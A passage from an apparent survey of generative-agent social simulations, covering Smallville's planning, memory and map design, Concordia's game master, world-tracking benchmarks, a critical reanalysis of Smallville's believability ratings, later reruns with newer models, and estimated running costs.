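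In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead let characters rewrite their identities and recorded what changed. Their 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, live in a desert without enough water for everyone. Each has a fixed original profile and a current one, which the model can revise only during reflection. As in Smallville, reflection starts when the importance of new memories reaches a threshold. The model then receives both profiles, some important memories, and an instruction that most reflections should change nothing.

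Lowering the threshold led to more revisions. In runs of 40 turns, five characters revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150, the value used in Smallville. There was only one run per threshold, but the result makes sense because a lower threshold gives characters more chances to revise. How fast a character appears to change therefore depends partly on a technical setting.

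In a separate set of nine longer runs, characters added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, and 27 of these concerned self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Hale, a water trader described in his profile as "constitutionally allergic to charity", revised his identity five times in one run and finally described himself as "capable of self-deception". He died before he could reflect in six of his nine runs, so the record overrepresents characters who survived.

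These changes may come more from the language model than from life in the desert. Its training may favour this kind of moral language, and showing it an old and a new profile side by side may imply that the character should have changed. Ng and colleagues have not yet run a comparison without assigned personas, which would help separate these explanations. They also do not treat a new boundary as evidence that a character will behave differently, because the simulation does not enforce boundaries.

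A larger experiment tested whether characters change in ways that fit what happened to them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, gave 100 personas a standard personality questionnaire, presented each with a life event such as retirement or divorce, asked for a first-person reflection and repeated the questionnaire. They tested 11 events with 11 language models. Scores changed more than they did on a retest without an event. But traits shifted about as often when research on people gave no reason to expect a change as when it did. The shifts were usually smaller than those in people, and the personas differed from one another only a quarter to a third as much as people do. Reflecting on a life event can therefore change how a character describes itself, even if the change isn't specific to the event or the character.

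In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) gave language models the same stories about 300 fictional employees over six workdays and asked for daily ratings of states such as engagement and team trust. On average, the models got the direction of known relationships right 84% of the time (for example, more conscientious people tend to be more engaged). But they generally failed to reproduce the correlations within one person's ratings from day to day, and larger models were not consistently more realistic. This suggests that a stronger model alone may not make a character change realistically, though the study does not test reflection itself because the models rated stories written in advance.

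Drift becomes a bigger problem when researchers want to study a group. *Stable Personas* (2026) warns that patterns in a simulated society may be artefacts if its members' personalities shift unpredictably. Characters may also drift towards one another. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, propose an index to detect this, though they have not yet tried it out:

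homogenisation = 1 − (variance between characters now / variance at the start)

If the variance in the characters' ratings of a mayoral candidate falls from 4 to 1 over a month, the index is 0.75. A high value does not prove anything is wrong, since real neighbours also influence each other's opinions. But someone who follows only one character could easily miss the change, because each character may remain believable while all of them become more alike.

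## How an agent plans, reacts, talks and moves through the game world

An agent's actions can each be sensible but make no sense together if the language model is just given a description of the situation every so often and asked what the character does next. This is the simplest way to turn memories into behaviour, and Park and colleagues show why it fails with the example of a student, Klaus Mueller. Given his background and the time, 12 pm, the model has him eat lunch. It has him eat lunch again at 12:30 and a third time at 1 pm.

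With a plan, Klaus reads over lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon, works on his research paper in the library at 1 pm and takes a walk in the park at 3 pm. Even without a plan, a memory of his first lunch might have kept him from eating a second if the prompt had included it. But memories of events cover only the past, and a student with a deadline has to start writing hours before it.

### From an outline of the day to five-minute actions

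Each entry in a plan has a place, a starting time and a duration. For example, Klaus plans to spend 180 minutes from 9 am at the desk in his dormitory room, reading and taking notes for his paper.

The program plans from the top down. The first prompt contains the character's summary description and an account of the previous day, and ends with the start of a numbered list. The model completes the list, dividing the day into five to eight chunks. For example, Eddy Lin, a 19-year-old music student who wants to spend more time on a new composition, plans to get up at 8 am and go to classes at 10. He will then compose from 1 to 5 pm, have dinner at 5:30, and finish his schoolwork before going to bed by 11.

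The program then has the model split each chunk into hours, and the hours into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's four hours of composing start with brainstorming, and the last hour includes a snack, a short walk around his workspace and some tidying up. Without this step, a painter might stand at an easel for four hours without moving, whereas a real painter would mix paint, take breaks and clean the brushes. Sixteen waking hours contain 64 to 192 of these actions.

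Planning from the day's outline down to five-minute actions keeps the small actions consistent with the purpose of the larger ones. But if the outline of Isabella's day leaves out the party, her five-minute actions will too, unless something during the day causes the program to plan again.

The characters in *GATSim*, the traffic simulation, sometimes made plans that didn't make sense, such as lunch at 19:00 or activities at times that had already passed. A few lines of code could catch activities scheduled in the past by comparing their starting times with the clock. Catching a badly timed lunch is harder because someone would have to specify when people normally eat, and then do the same for every other activity. Characters also often failed when they tried to do something together. In Smallville, the model writes each character's plan separately, so two characters meet as agreed only if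 both plans contain the same place and time.

### John sees Eddy in the garden

An agent sometimes has to change its plan in response to what it observes. In the main published example, John Lin has come home early from the pharmacy and at 4:56 pm sees his son Eddy taking a short walk in the garden. The program must decide whether John should continue with his plan or react. Most observations need no reaction. For example, a painter at work repeatedly observes the easel and can safely ignore it.

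Whether Eddy's walk in the garden matters to John depends on their relationship and on why Eddy is walking, so the program searches John's memories with two queries. The first is about John's relationship with Eddy, and the second restates what Eddy is doing. The model summarises the results: Eddy is John's son, he has been working on a composition for his class, and he likes to walk around the garden when he is thinking about music. The first query alone might have missed the last memory, which connects the walk to the composition.

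The next prompt combines this summary with John's description, the time, the observation and the fact that he is home early. It also includes the question of whether John should react and, if so, how. The model generates the suggestion that he could ask Eddy about the composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and starts a conversation, because the reaction involves another character.

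### Conversations, one line at a time

Smallville's program generates each line of a conversation with a separate prompt for whoever is speaking. If the model wrote the whole conversation at once, the prompt would include both characters' memories, and John might refer to something only Eddy knew.

John's first prompt contains the summary of his memories about Eddy and his intention to ask about the project. The model writes, "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?" Eddy may or may not react to this new event. The program searches his memories for his relationship with John and for anything related to what John just said. It retrieves that John is his father, is caring and likes to hear about his schoolwork. From these memories and the dialogue so far, the model writes Eddy's reply, saying that walks around the garden have been clearing his head. They continue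 this way until one of them decides to stop.

The dialogue tends to be too polite for a family, but because each character has a separate prompt, one can know something another does not, and news has to spread through conversation. One morning, as Eddy was leaving the house, he told his father, John, about the composition. Mei got up soon afterwards and asked whether Eddy had already left, and John told her what he had just heard.

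### From a sentence to a place on the map

When the model writes that Eddy is taking a short walk around his workspace, the program has to choose a location for him. It represents Smallville as a tree with the whole town at the root. Areas such as houses and shops branch off from the root, and these branch into rooms and then objects. Each branch means that one thing contains another, and the program can turn this into a sentence for a prompt, such as "there is a stove in the kitchen".

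Each character has its own partial copy of this tree. At the start, the copy covers the character's home, workplace and usual shops, and the program adds other areas as the character walks into them. The copy records each object as the character last saw it, so it can be out of date, which is an advantage in a simulation of people. If Eddy emptied the refrigerator while John was at work, John's copy would still show food in it until he came home.

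To find a place for Eddy's walk, the program works down his copy of the tree. The first prompt gives the model his current position at his bedroom desk, the rooms of his house and the areas he knows, which include Johnson Park, Hobbs Cafe and the Rose and Crown Pub. It also includes an instruction to prefer the current area if the activity is possible there. The model chooses the Lin family's house. The program then prompts it for a part of the house, and it chooses the garden. The program repeats this step until it reaches the end of a branch. Ordinary game pathfinding code then works out a route and moves Eddy's figure along it.

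The language model also determines how an action changes an object. When Isabella makes an espresso for a customer, the program prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state, and the model changes it from "off" to "brewing coffee". This requires no hand-written rules for coffee machines. However, the prompt covers only the object in use, so making an espresso doesn't reduce the supply of beans.

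A game server keeps the shared record of the town in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It lists each character's location, current action and the object they are using. At each time step, the server updates the map to match this record. Characters observe only the people and things within a set visual range.

### Closed shops, a shared bathroom and lunch at the bar

The researchers drew a collision map that stops characters from walking through walls, but nothing similar enforced rules about when and how people use a place. Smallville's shops close at around 5 pm, but a few characters occasionally went in later. The college dormitory has a bathroom for one person, and some characters entered while somebody else was inside. Park and colleagues attribute this to the bathroom's name, since dormitory bathrooms usually serve several people at once and the characters treated this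 one the same way. They also say their characters can wait outside an occupied bathroom, so the behaviour was evidently inconsistent.

Generative Agents suggests adding such rules to the description of a place, for instance by calling the room a "one-person bathroom". This is easy to do and may well work for the bathroom. Closing times are harder because the model would also have to compare them with the clock every time. A programmer could make the shop door lock at 5 pm instead, but would have to write that extra rule by hand.

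The third error became more common as characters learned more about the town. Many first went to the café for lunch, but some switched to a nearby bar after discovering it, although the researchers had intended the bar as a place to meet later in the day. Every place a character discovers becomes another option in the location prompt, and the tree lists the bar without indicating what it is for. Park and colleagues allow that the town may have "spontaneously developed an afternoon drinking habit". An observer would notice the error only when many characters had lunch at the bar, since one character doing so would look normal.

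### Concordia's game master

The main alternative to a map is a narrator. Google DeepMind's *Concordia*, a software library for simulations with generative agents, borrows the idea from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In these games, players say what they want to do, and a game master describes the world and decides what happens. In Concordia, the game master is a program that uses a language model to do this.

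Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, gave both the characters and the game master a memory modelled on Smallville's. A character's output is only an attempt, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master answers with an event statement, a sentence that settles what actually happened. In slightly simplified notation:

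*e* ~ *p*( · | *f*(*z*), *a*)

Here *a* is the attempted action and *z* is a set of statements about the world, such as who is where and who owns what. The function *f* arranges these statements into a prompt, and *p* gives the probabilities of the language model's possible answers. The event *e* is a random draw from those answers, so the same attempt in the same world can succeed in one run and fail in another.

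Researchers can define grounded variables for facts that are too important to leave to the language model's random sampling, such as money or votes. Ordinary code keeps track of these variables. If a character tries to spend more money than it has, the game master can refuse the action and tell the character that it was invalid.

Within each step, the game master processes the characters in a random order. It first sends each character what it can observe, which may include its own location but not those of other characters. It then asks for an action, writes the event statement, updates the variables and checks whether the simulation should end. An option to process several characters at the same time made simulations much faster but often led to inconsistencies. For example, if two characters reach for the last loaf of bread, the second character's prompt has to include what the first character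 did.

A game master can also hand control to another that advances time in smaller steps. In a simulated fishing village, the main game master might advance an hour at a time. When somebody goes fishing, a second game master simulates the trip in smaller steps and returns its memories to the first. Conversations in the library's examples work the same way.

Planning is optional in Concordia, where characters are built from modules called components and researchers can include one for plans. In the basic approach, the model answers three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the character is, and what such a person would do here. These questions concern the present moment, so a character without a plan depends on its memories to avoid repeating actions, such as Klaus's second lunch.

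### What each design makes easy

Concordia works well for actions that nobody anticipated. In Smallville, Isabella could announce that she was building a stage in the park, but no stage would appear, because the tree contains only objects that the researchers put there. Concordia's game master can write that the stage is finished, or that it collapsed, and later prompts can refer to it. The game master can also handle the closed shop in a sentence, if its prompt includes the opening hours. Researchers can set up a new scenario in words, without drawing a map.

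Smallville's map is better for anything that depends on space. The server calculates where everybody is and who is close enough to see whom, and an observer can check both on the screen. Characters meet because their routes cross, whereas in Concordia they meet if the game master writes that they do. Vezhnevets and colleagues give an example event statement in which Alice goes to the grocery store and meets Bob in the cereal aisle. If Alice only attempted to go shopping, the game master added the meeting. This matters for studies of emergent behaviour because friendships and rumours in such a simulation may start with encounters that the game master added.

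### Later versions of the game master

Concordia's developers have since moved some of the game master's work into ordinary code. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a copy of the library's release notes, records the problems they ran into. Until June 2024, conversations very commonly ran much too long, and a later version stopped conversation scenes after three steps by default. In September 2024 the developers rewrote a prompt because the game master equivocated too often. They also added a setting that prevents the amount of any item in a character's inventory from increasing, so goods cannot appear from nowhere. In August 2025 they replaced some of the model calls that produce and deliver observations with simple text editing.

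Observations were a particular difficulty because a narrator with access to all the facts can reveal something a character has no way of knowing when it describes a scene to them. According to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), users can now prevent such leaks by turning off model-written observations, and can filter events by location. Smallville similarly limited agents' observations to their visual range from the start.

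The biggest redesign came with version 2 in July 2025. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a game master built, like the characters, from interchangeable components. Users can let it act freely, tie it closely to fixed rules or choose something in between. They can also choose whether characters take turns, as in a conversation, act simultaneously, like traders submitting orders to a market, or act at any time, as people do on social media.

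The right settings depend on what the simulation is for. Some users want to compare AI systems, some want a good story and some want to model real social processes. The paper warns that no single scenario can serve all three groups equally well. A game master that favours satisfying outcomes may allow physically inconsistent events to produce them. A Valentine's party that everybody attends might make a better story than one with five guests, but it would teach a researcher nothing about how invitations spread.

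Researchers who use Concordia for experiments tend to restrict it further. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), characters chose their actions from multiple-choice lists, and an extra component determined which other characters each action affected. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) recreated laboratory experiments as a series of scenes. Each scene fixed the place, the people present and the events, but characters could still describe their intentions freely. These limits make runs easier to compare, but they remove much of the open-endedness that distinguishes a game master from a conventional program.

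United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced a web application that lets users set up simulations without programming and includes 38 ready-made scenarios. The application's version of Concordia includes two small corrections to the game master.

### How well a model keeps track of a world

How well a game master works depends on how well its model predicts the consequences of actions. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,632 tasks in which a model must predict how a simulated environment responds to an action, given everything that has happened so far. The best of the 20 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% of tasks correct. When a change had to spread to other objects that depended on it, average accuracy across all models fell to 5.1%.

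These tasks come from environments for training AI agents, where a prediction is right or wrong. In a simulated town, a plausible prediction is often enough, but many facts about the town depend on one another. If Hobbs Cafe burned down, Isabella would lose her workplace, her guests would need another venue, and every plan to have lunch there would be out of date. A game master that overlooked one of these consequences could send guests to a building that no longer existed.

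Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) give one reason for such errors in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*. Deleting a computer file often produces no visible response. If the model has only a transcript of the session, which doesn't explicitly state that the file is gone, it may display the file's contents many turns later. Their system therefore saves the state of the environment separately. The model proposes a response and a list of changes, and a program checks the changes before saving them. Across nine environments, including websites and text games, this produced more faithful responses and more consistent long interactions than conventional prompting. Silent changes can also happen in a simulated town, such as when a character pockets a key or leaves a door unlocked.

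*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) uses a similar design for games with a human player, combining a narrator with a saved record like Smallville's. When the player enters a tavern, the model returns a description of the scene and a proposed change to the player's recorded position. Before the program saves the change, code checks that it has the right format, that whoever proposed it may alter that record, and that it breaks no rule of the game. The narrator therefore cannot change a recorded fact merely by describing it differently.

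Details outside the record can still become inconsistent. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger switched between the left hand and the right. Huang and colleagues could fix this by adding the finger to the character's file, but designers would then have to predict which details will matter. Much of the appeal of a game master was that designers didn't have to do this. Only about five people have informally tried the system, and Huang and colleagues have not yet run their planned study of whether a persistent world improves players' experience.

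## How believability was tested and what the tests found

A language model can write a plausible sentence for a character even if the character's memory isn't working. Park and colleagues therefore tested how much the stored memories, reflections and plans contribute to believability by interviewing the characters and comparing the complete design's answers with those from versions that lacked parts of it. They also let all 25 characters interact for two game days and counted who heard the news, who got to know whom and who came to the party.

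### The interviews

The interviews used 25 questions in five categories. To test self-knowledge, the interviewer asked characters to introduce themselves or describe a typical weekday. Memory questions included who was running for mayor, and questions about plans included what the character would be doing at 10 pm. To test reactions, the interviewer described emergencies, such as a burning breakfast or a fire in the street. For reflection, characters had to judge themselves or others, for example by saying whom they would like to spend time with and why.

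Four versions of the program answered the questions: one with access to the whole memory stream, one without reflections, one without reflections or plans, and one with no access to the stream. Removing parts of a system to see what they contribute is called an ablation. Park and colleagues treat the version without memories as representative of earlier characters based on language models. For a human comparison, they hired a different crowdworker for each of the 25 characters. The worker watched a replay of the character's life, inspected its memory stream and answered in its voice.

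The researchers then recruited 100 evaluators in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Each evaluator watched a replay of one randomly chosen character and could read everything in its memory. The evaluator then saw one question from each category, with answers from all five conditions, and ranked the conditions by believability. The first three columns below give the published results, and the last gives a conversion explained in the next part.

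| Condition | Rating | Uncertainty | Chance that the full design beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No memories, reflections or plans | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

### What the ratings mean

The ratings come from TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft built to match players of similar ability on Xbox Live. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it as a generalisation of the Elo ratings used in chess. It handles matches with more than two players, so it can treat one evaluator's ranking as a five-player match.

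TrueSkill represents a player's skill as a bell curve whose mean, μ, is the best estimate of the skill and whose standard deviation, σ, is the uncertainty about that estimate. On Xbox Live, a new player starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, or about 8.33. After each match, TrueSkill adjusts the estimates to make the observed result more likely.

A better player can still lose, because performance varies from match to match. TrueSkill assumes that performance follows another bell curve around the player's skill, with a standard deviation β. By default, β is half the starting uncertainty, or about 4.17. The probability that A beats B is then:

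P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For the full design against the version without reflections, the difference in ratings is 3.01 and the square root is 5.98. Dividing the difference by the square root gives 0.50, and 69% of the curve lies below 0.50.

Park and colleagues do not report these percentages, which follow from the published ratings only if the researchers used the default settings. That is plausible because the five ratings average 25.3, close to the default starting value. If they did, an evaluator would still have preferred the version without reflections about three times in ten.

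Removing reflections lowers the rating by 3.01 points, and then removing plans lowers it by another 1.24. Removing observations as well lowers it by a further 4.43 points, about half of the total drop from the full design. The version with plans but no reflections would beat the one with neither only 58% of the time. The paper's abstract describes observation, planning and reflection as each contributing "critically", which seems a strong word for planning on this evidence. However, the researchers always removed the parts in the same order. They did not test a version with reflections but no plans, which might have shown a larger or smaller contribution from planning.

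Park and colleagues also ran a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether the ranks differ between conditions by more than chance would explain. The differences were highly significant overall (H = 150.29, p < 0.001) and between every pair of conditions except the crowdworkers and the version without memories. The test assumes independent ranks, but an evaluator who ranks one condition first cannot rank another first. The Friedman test accounts for this dependence. If each evaluator gave one complete ranking without ties, the published result implies a Friedman statistic of about 120, far above the 18.5 needed for p < 0.001.

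### An effect size of 8.16

Park and colleagues reported that the full design improved on the version without memories by a Cohen's *d* of 8.16, "or eight standard deviations". Cohen's *d* normally divides the difference between two averages by the spread among individuals, and by convention 0.8 counts as a large effect.

The researchers used TrueSkill's σ as the spread when calculating *d*, but σ measures uncertainty about a rating, not how much people's judgements or the characters' answers vary. Similarly, knowing a country's average height to within a millimetre doesn't mean that everyone there is nearly the same height. More evaluators would generally make σ smaller and so raise *d*, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

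The published figures also do not give 8.16 with the usual pooled formula:

*d* = (29.89 − 21.21) / √((0.72² + 0.70²) / 2) ≈ 12.2

This recalculation has the same problem with σ, so it is not a better estimate of the effect. Dividing the difference by β, TrueSkill's assumed variation in performance, gives about 2.1. That is still a large effect, but β is a setting, not a measurement from the study. The estimated 93% chance of winning is easier to interpret than any of these numbers.

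### Limits of the interview test

All the versions answered from the history of a character that had lived through two days with the full design. Park and colleagues did this because separate simulations would have diverged, giving the versions different events to talk about. They argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since a character that had lived without plans or reflections would have had a less sensible history to draw on. That seems right for the interviews, but the experiment did not test whether such a character would behave less believably in the town, for example whether one without plans would eat lunch three times.

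The choice of questions favoured the full design. A character without access to its memories cannot know who is running for mayor, and one without plans has to guess what it will be doing at 10 pm. Such questions fairly test whether each part of the program works, but the full design's lead over the version without memories partly reflects its access to the relevant facts. The published ratings combine all five categories of question, so they do not show how much the versions differed on questions that require hardly any memories, such as what a character would do if its breakfast were burning.

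The crowdworkers are a modest baseline. Each learned about an agent's life from a replay and then improvised answers as that agent. The paper's first author checked only whether their answers to one question, about a typical weekday, were coherent and in character. Four of the 25 sets of answers failed, and other workers rewrote them. Park and colleagues say they meant the comparison to reflect basic human competence, not the best people can do. The result therefore doesn't show that generative agents are more believable than people in general, or than characters written by a professional author.

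Rankings also don't establish whether any answer is convincing, since an evaluator has to put one of the five first even if none is. And because each answer is ranked separately from the character's other answers, a character can rank well without being consistent. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) criticises evaluations of simulated people for rewarding individual answers that sound plausible without checking whether they fit together. The Smallville paper contains a possible example, in two statements that are each believable on their own. Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam Moore, whereas John tells a reporter that he, Tom and Yuriko have all agreed to vote for Sam. Tom may have changed his mind, John may be wrong, or the conversations may come from different runs.

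### Two days in Smallville

The second evaluation covered the town as a whole. At the start, only Sam knew he was running for mayor and only Isabella knew about her party. After two game days, the researchers asked all 25 characters about both. They also searched the memory streams for the conversation in which each character had heard the news, to rule out lucky guesses. Eight characters knew about the candidacy and 13 about the party, including Sam and Isabella, and none had invented the knowledge.

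To measure relationships, the researchers asked each character whether it knew of each of the others. They counted a pair as connected if both said yes, and calculated the network's density:

density = 2 × connected pairs / (25 × 24)

The density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. The average character knew of four others at the start and about 18 at the end. This shows that characters met and remembered one another, but knowing of somebody is a weak form of relationship. People who already live in a small town also probably would not make 14 new acquaintances in two days. *Sentipolis* (2026) gives characters emotions that carry over from one meeting to the next. It reports that they formed reciprocal relationships and a stable community structure that did not appear with the original design, a difference that density alone would not reveal.

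Twelve characters heard about the party from Isabella or others, and five of them came. The researchers interviewed the other seven. Three had conflicting commitments. Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go on the day of the party. Real people do this too, so the failure is believable, though it may also come from the way the program plans each day.

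These numbers come from one run, and the researchers had no similar human town to compare them with. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests that the numbers depend heavily on who knows whom. It used the language model DeepSeek to decide whether characters would pass on the invitation and whether they would attend, and fitted simple probability formulas to the answers. It then simulated two days of word of mouth among 25 characters without running the full program for each character.

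When each character in the simulation had about six acquaintances, the invitation reached 11.4 characters on average and 4.5 attended, close to the 13 and five in Smallville. The invitation reached about seven characters with four acquaintances each, about 19 with ten, and all 25 when everyone who had heard could talk to everyone else. The simulation did not use Smallville's actual network of relationships, so the close match at six acquaintances is partly due to choosing a suitable number. But because a much simpler model can produce similar totals, they are weak evidence for the details of Smallville's memory design. The simpler model could not have produced Maria's invitation to Klaus or anything they said.

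### Embellished memories

The characters seldom invented whole experiences. When they could not retrieve an event, they usually said they did not know. In the sample interview, Klaus Mueller said he was not sure who Kane Martinez was, which is correct because nobody by that name lives in Smallville. Only 6 of 453 answers about acquaintances (1.3%) were made up.

More often, the characters added false details to something true. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but told her interviewer that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. The model had evidently mixed information from its training data about the 18th-century author of that name with Yuriko's knowledge of her neighbour.

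The two errors differ in how easy they are to notice. Most people would wonder why an 18th-century author was living next door to Yuriko, but the announcement Isabella invented is the kind a candidate might make. Evaluators could have checked it against her memory stream, but their session lasted only about 30 minutes. An invented detail may also make an answer more believable because it is specific. The 1.3% covers only whether characters knew one another, and the paper does not report how often their longer answers contained embellishments.

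### Politeness and cooperation

Mei Lin often greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and ended by telling him it had been good talking to him "as always". Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, made her so formal. It may also have made Isabella so agreeable. They did not compare models with and without it.

Some later work supports them. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) argues that instruction tuning weakens or removes negative human traits, so simulations underrepresent people who have them. It recommends simulating people with base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been instruction-tuned. *SODE* (2026), which studies language models in social dilemmas, reports that instruction-tuned models often comply passively in ways others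 can exploit. Models trained to reason at length tended instead to pursue short-term gains, which made cooperation unstable. Using a newer model might therefore correct Isabella's excessive agreeableness but introduce another fault.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) points to evidence against the explanation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the base version of the open model Llama-3-8B already cooperated too much, and that instruction tuning weakened this tendency. However, they tested only one pair of models on one game, and excessive cooperation in a game may have a different cause from an agent's formal speech to her husband. Running Smallville with the base and tuned versions of the same model would be a more direct test.

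Excessive politeness is hard to detect by judging believability, because a polite couple is believable. Taillandier and colleagues warn that researchers may mistake cooperative dialogue for plausible social behaviour when it is a product of the model's training.

### Reruns with newer models

In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran the town with GPT-4.1-mini to study how characters respond to the threat of disease. Three of their runs left out the disease, so they resemble the original. Just before the party, 13, 12 and 13 characters knew about it, almost the same as in 2023. Attendance was higher, at 8, 6 and 8 guests. The broad result is therefore repeatable, although the guest list varies. Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam came to all three parties, while six others came to only one or two.

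Besides using a newer model, Choi and colleagues required it to answer in a fixed format, because invalid answers had often triggered a default action such as going to the park. They also prompted it to reason step by step before most decisions. To decide whether to start a conversation, the original program asked the model for a yes or no, and small differences in the prompt's wording could change the answer. The new version asks for a score from 0 to 10 and converts it into a probability, so a score of 7 leads to a conversation 70% of the time. For interviews, the researchers gave the model up to 1,000 relevant memories directly, instead of a summary of a smaller selection as in the original program, and found the answers much more accurate.

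Any of these changes could have affected attendance, as could the counting method, which included anyone who visited the café between 5 and 7 pm. The runs therefore do not show whether GPT-4.1-mini is better at getting characters to a party. The characters also still relied on knowledge from outside their world. In pilot tests, some tried to arrange meetings on Zoom, which does not exist in Smallville, so the researchers had to restrict them to talking face to face.

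In the disease condition, characters read an article about swine flu on the evening before the party. Across three runs, only one, two and one of them visited the café during party hours, and Isabella postponed the party in two of the runs. An article about diabetes, tested in one run, had no such effect, and seven guests came. The characters responded sensibly to whether a disease was infectious. But the planning prompt for the swine flu condition also included a statement that a few neighbours had seemed unwell and a question about how the news might affect the character's social interactions. This wording may have caused some of the caution.

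The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) turns Smallville into a student exercise with three characters in a café. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with matching personalities, and Bernard is their moody manager. Maeve has the standard memory. Dolores's retrieval formula has a fourth term for a memory's emotional charge, which counts 1.5 times as much if the emotion is negative. A harsh remark from Bernard is therefore more likely to be retrieved into her prompt than equally strong praise.

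This tests a single change in the design, which *Infected Smallville* cannot do because it makes many changes at once. The altered character also experiences the consequences of the change, unlike in the 2023 ablations. However, Dolores and Maeve work in the same café, so if Dolores becomes gloomy, her conversations may affect Maeve as well. Van Duijn and colleagues write that the change has measurable effects and that a single word in a personality description can alter a character's behaviour, but their chapter contains no table of results, so it is more useful as an experimental design than as evidence about the outcome.

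Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*. They used the Smallville design to simulate ten social events, each with four to eight characters who had different goals and knew only part of the arrangements. For the comparison, people controlled some of the characters, either choosing one of a model's three suggestions or writing their own. Two language models then scored the complete records from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether characters were in the right place at the right time and stayed in role.

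Averaged over the five criteria, the human-controlled runs scored 3.19, GPT-5.2 scored 2.96, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 2.81 and GPT-4o scored 2.70. Since GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2 were also the judges, any bias towards their own work would have narrowed their gap with the human-controlled runs. The human score is not very high, which may be due as much to how the judges scored as to how believably the people acted.

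The study also examined individual decisions, which the 2023 interviews could not do. People agreed least with the model about how important a memory was. Their choice matched the model's top choice among three candidates in 29.3% of cases, slightly below the 33% expected from random choice. Replacing the importance ratings alone brought only small and inconsistent improvements, so the ratings were not the main cause of poor behaviour.

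Training small open models on people's choices for all the decisions helped much more. In one event, Isabella was supposed to host a coffee tasting at her café. Before the training, she invited nobody, another character spread false details, and no one came. Afterward, she told the others about the tasting, they passed the news on, and most of them attended.

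## What a simulation costs and how the cost is cut

Simulating 25 characters for two game days took Park and colleagues several days and cost thousands of dollars in language model fees. They did not itemise the fees, and *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to the whole study, so the total may cover more than one run. At that price, few researchers could afford to simulate a year, or even to repeat a run enough times to tell a real effect from chance.

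### Which steps call the model

Almost every part of the Smallville design needs the language model.

| Step | When the program calls the model |
|---|---|
| Rating importance | Once for each new memory |
| Reflecting | Two or three times a day, with several calls each time |
| Planning | Once a day for the outline, then again to split it into hours and short actions |
| Choosing a place | About three times per action, for the building, the room and the object |
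| Carrying out an action | Once for the emojis, and once more if the action changes an object |
| Reacting | When an observation might matter, to summarise memories and decide |
| Talking | At least once per line, plus summaries of each speaker's memories |
| Updating the self-description | At regular intervals |

Each of a character's 64 to 192 short actions per day takes about five calls for the place, the emojis and the object, which adds up to 320 to 960 calls. Xie, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Metropolis*, recorded 40 game days of the original program and counted an average of 56,700 calls a day, or 2,268 per character. On this rough count, more than half of the calls come from other steps, such as rating memories, reacting and talking.

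The program makes about 5,000 calls between noon and 1 pm, when characters have long conversations, but only about 800 between 6 and 7 am, when they are getting up.

### An estimate at 2026 prices

Providers charge separately for input and output tokens. Calls in the recordings averaged 642.6 input tokens and 21.9 output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and the mid-sized GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The large GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Multiplying the token counts by these prices gives the following estimate.

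| | One character, one day | 25 characters, two days |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 2,268 | 113,400 |
| Input tokens | 1.46 million | 72.9 million |
| Output tokens | 50,000 | 2.5 million |
| Cost with GPT-6 Luna | $0.17 | $8.53 |
| Cost with GPT-6 Sol | $3.41 | $171 |
| Cost with GPT-6 Astra | $17.06 | $853 |

Prices have fallen quickly. In June 2026, Luna's predecessor cost $1 and $6 per million tokens, so the two-day run would have cost about $88. At the end of July, OpenAI lowered that model's prices to $0.20 and $1.20, which would bring the run to less than $18.

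The number of tokens is less certain than the prices. Yu and colleagues measured only 25.4 million tokens for 25 characters over two days, about a third of the total in the table. With Luna, that many tokens would cost around $3. The cost could also be higher than estimated, because the estimate assumes that a newer model would answer as briefly as the old one. If it wrote 200 tokens per call, perhaps because it reasoned before answering, the run would cost about $19.

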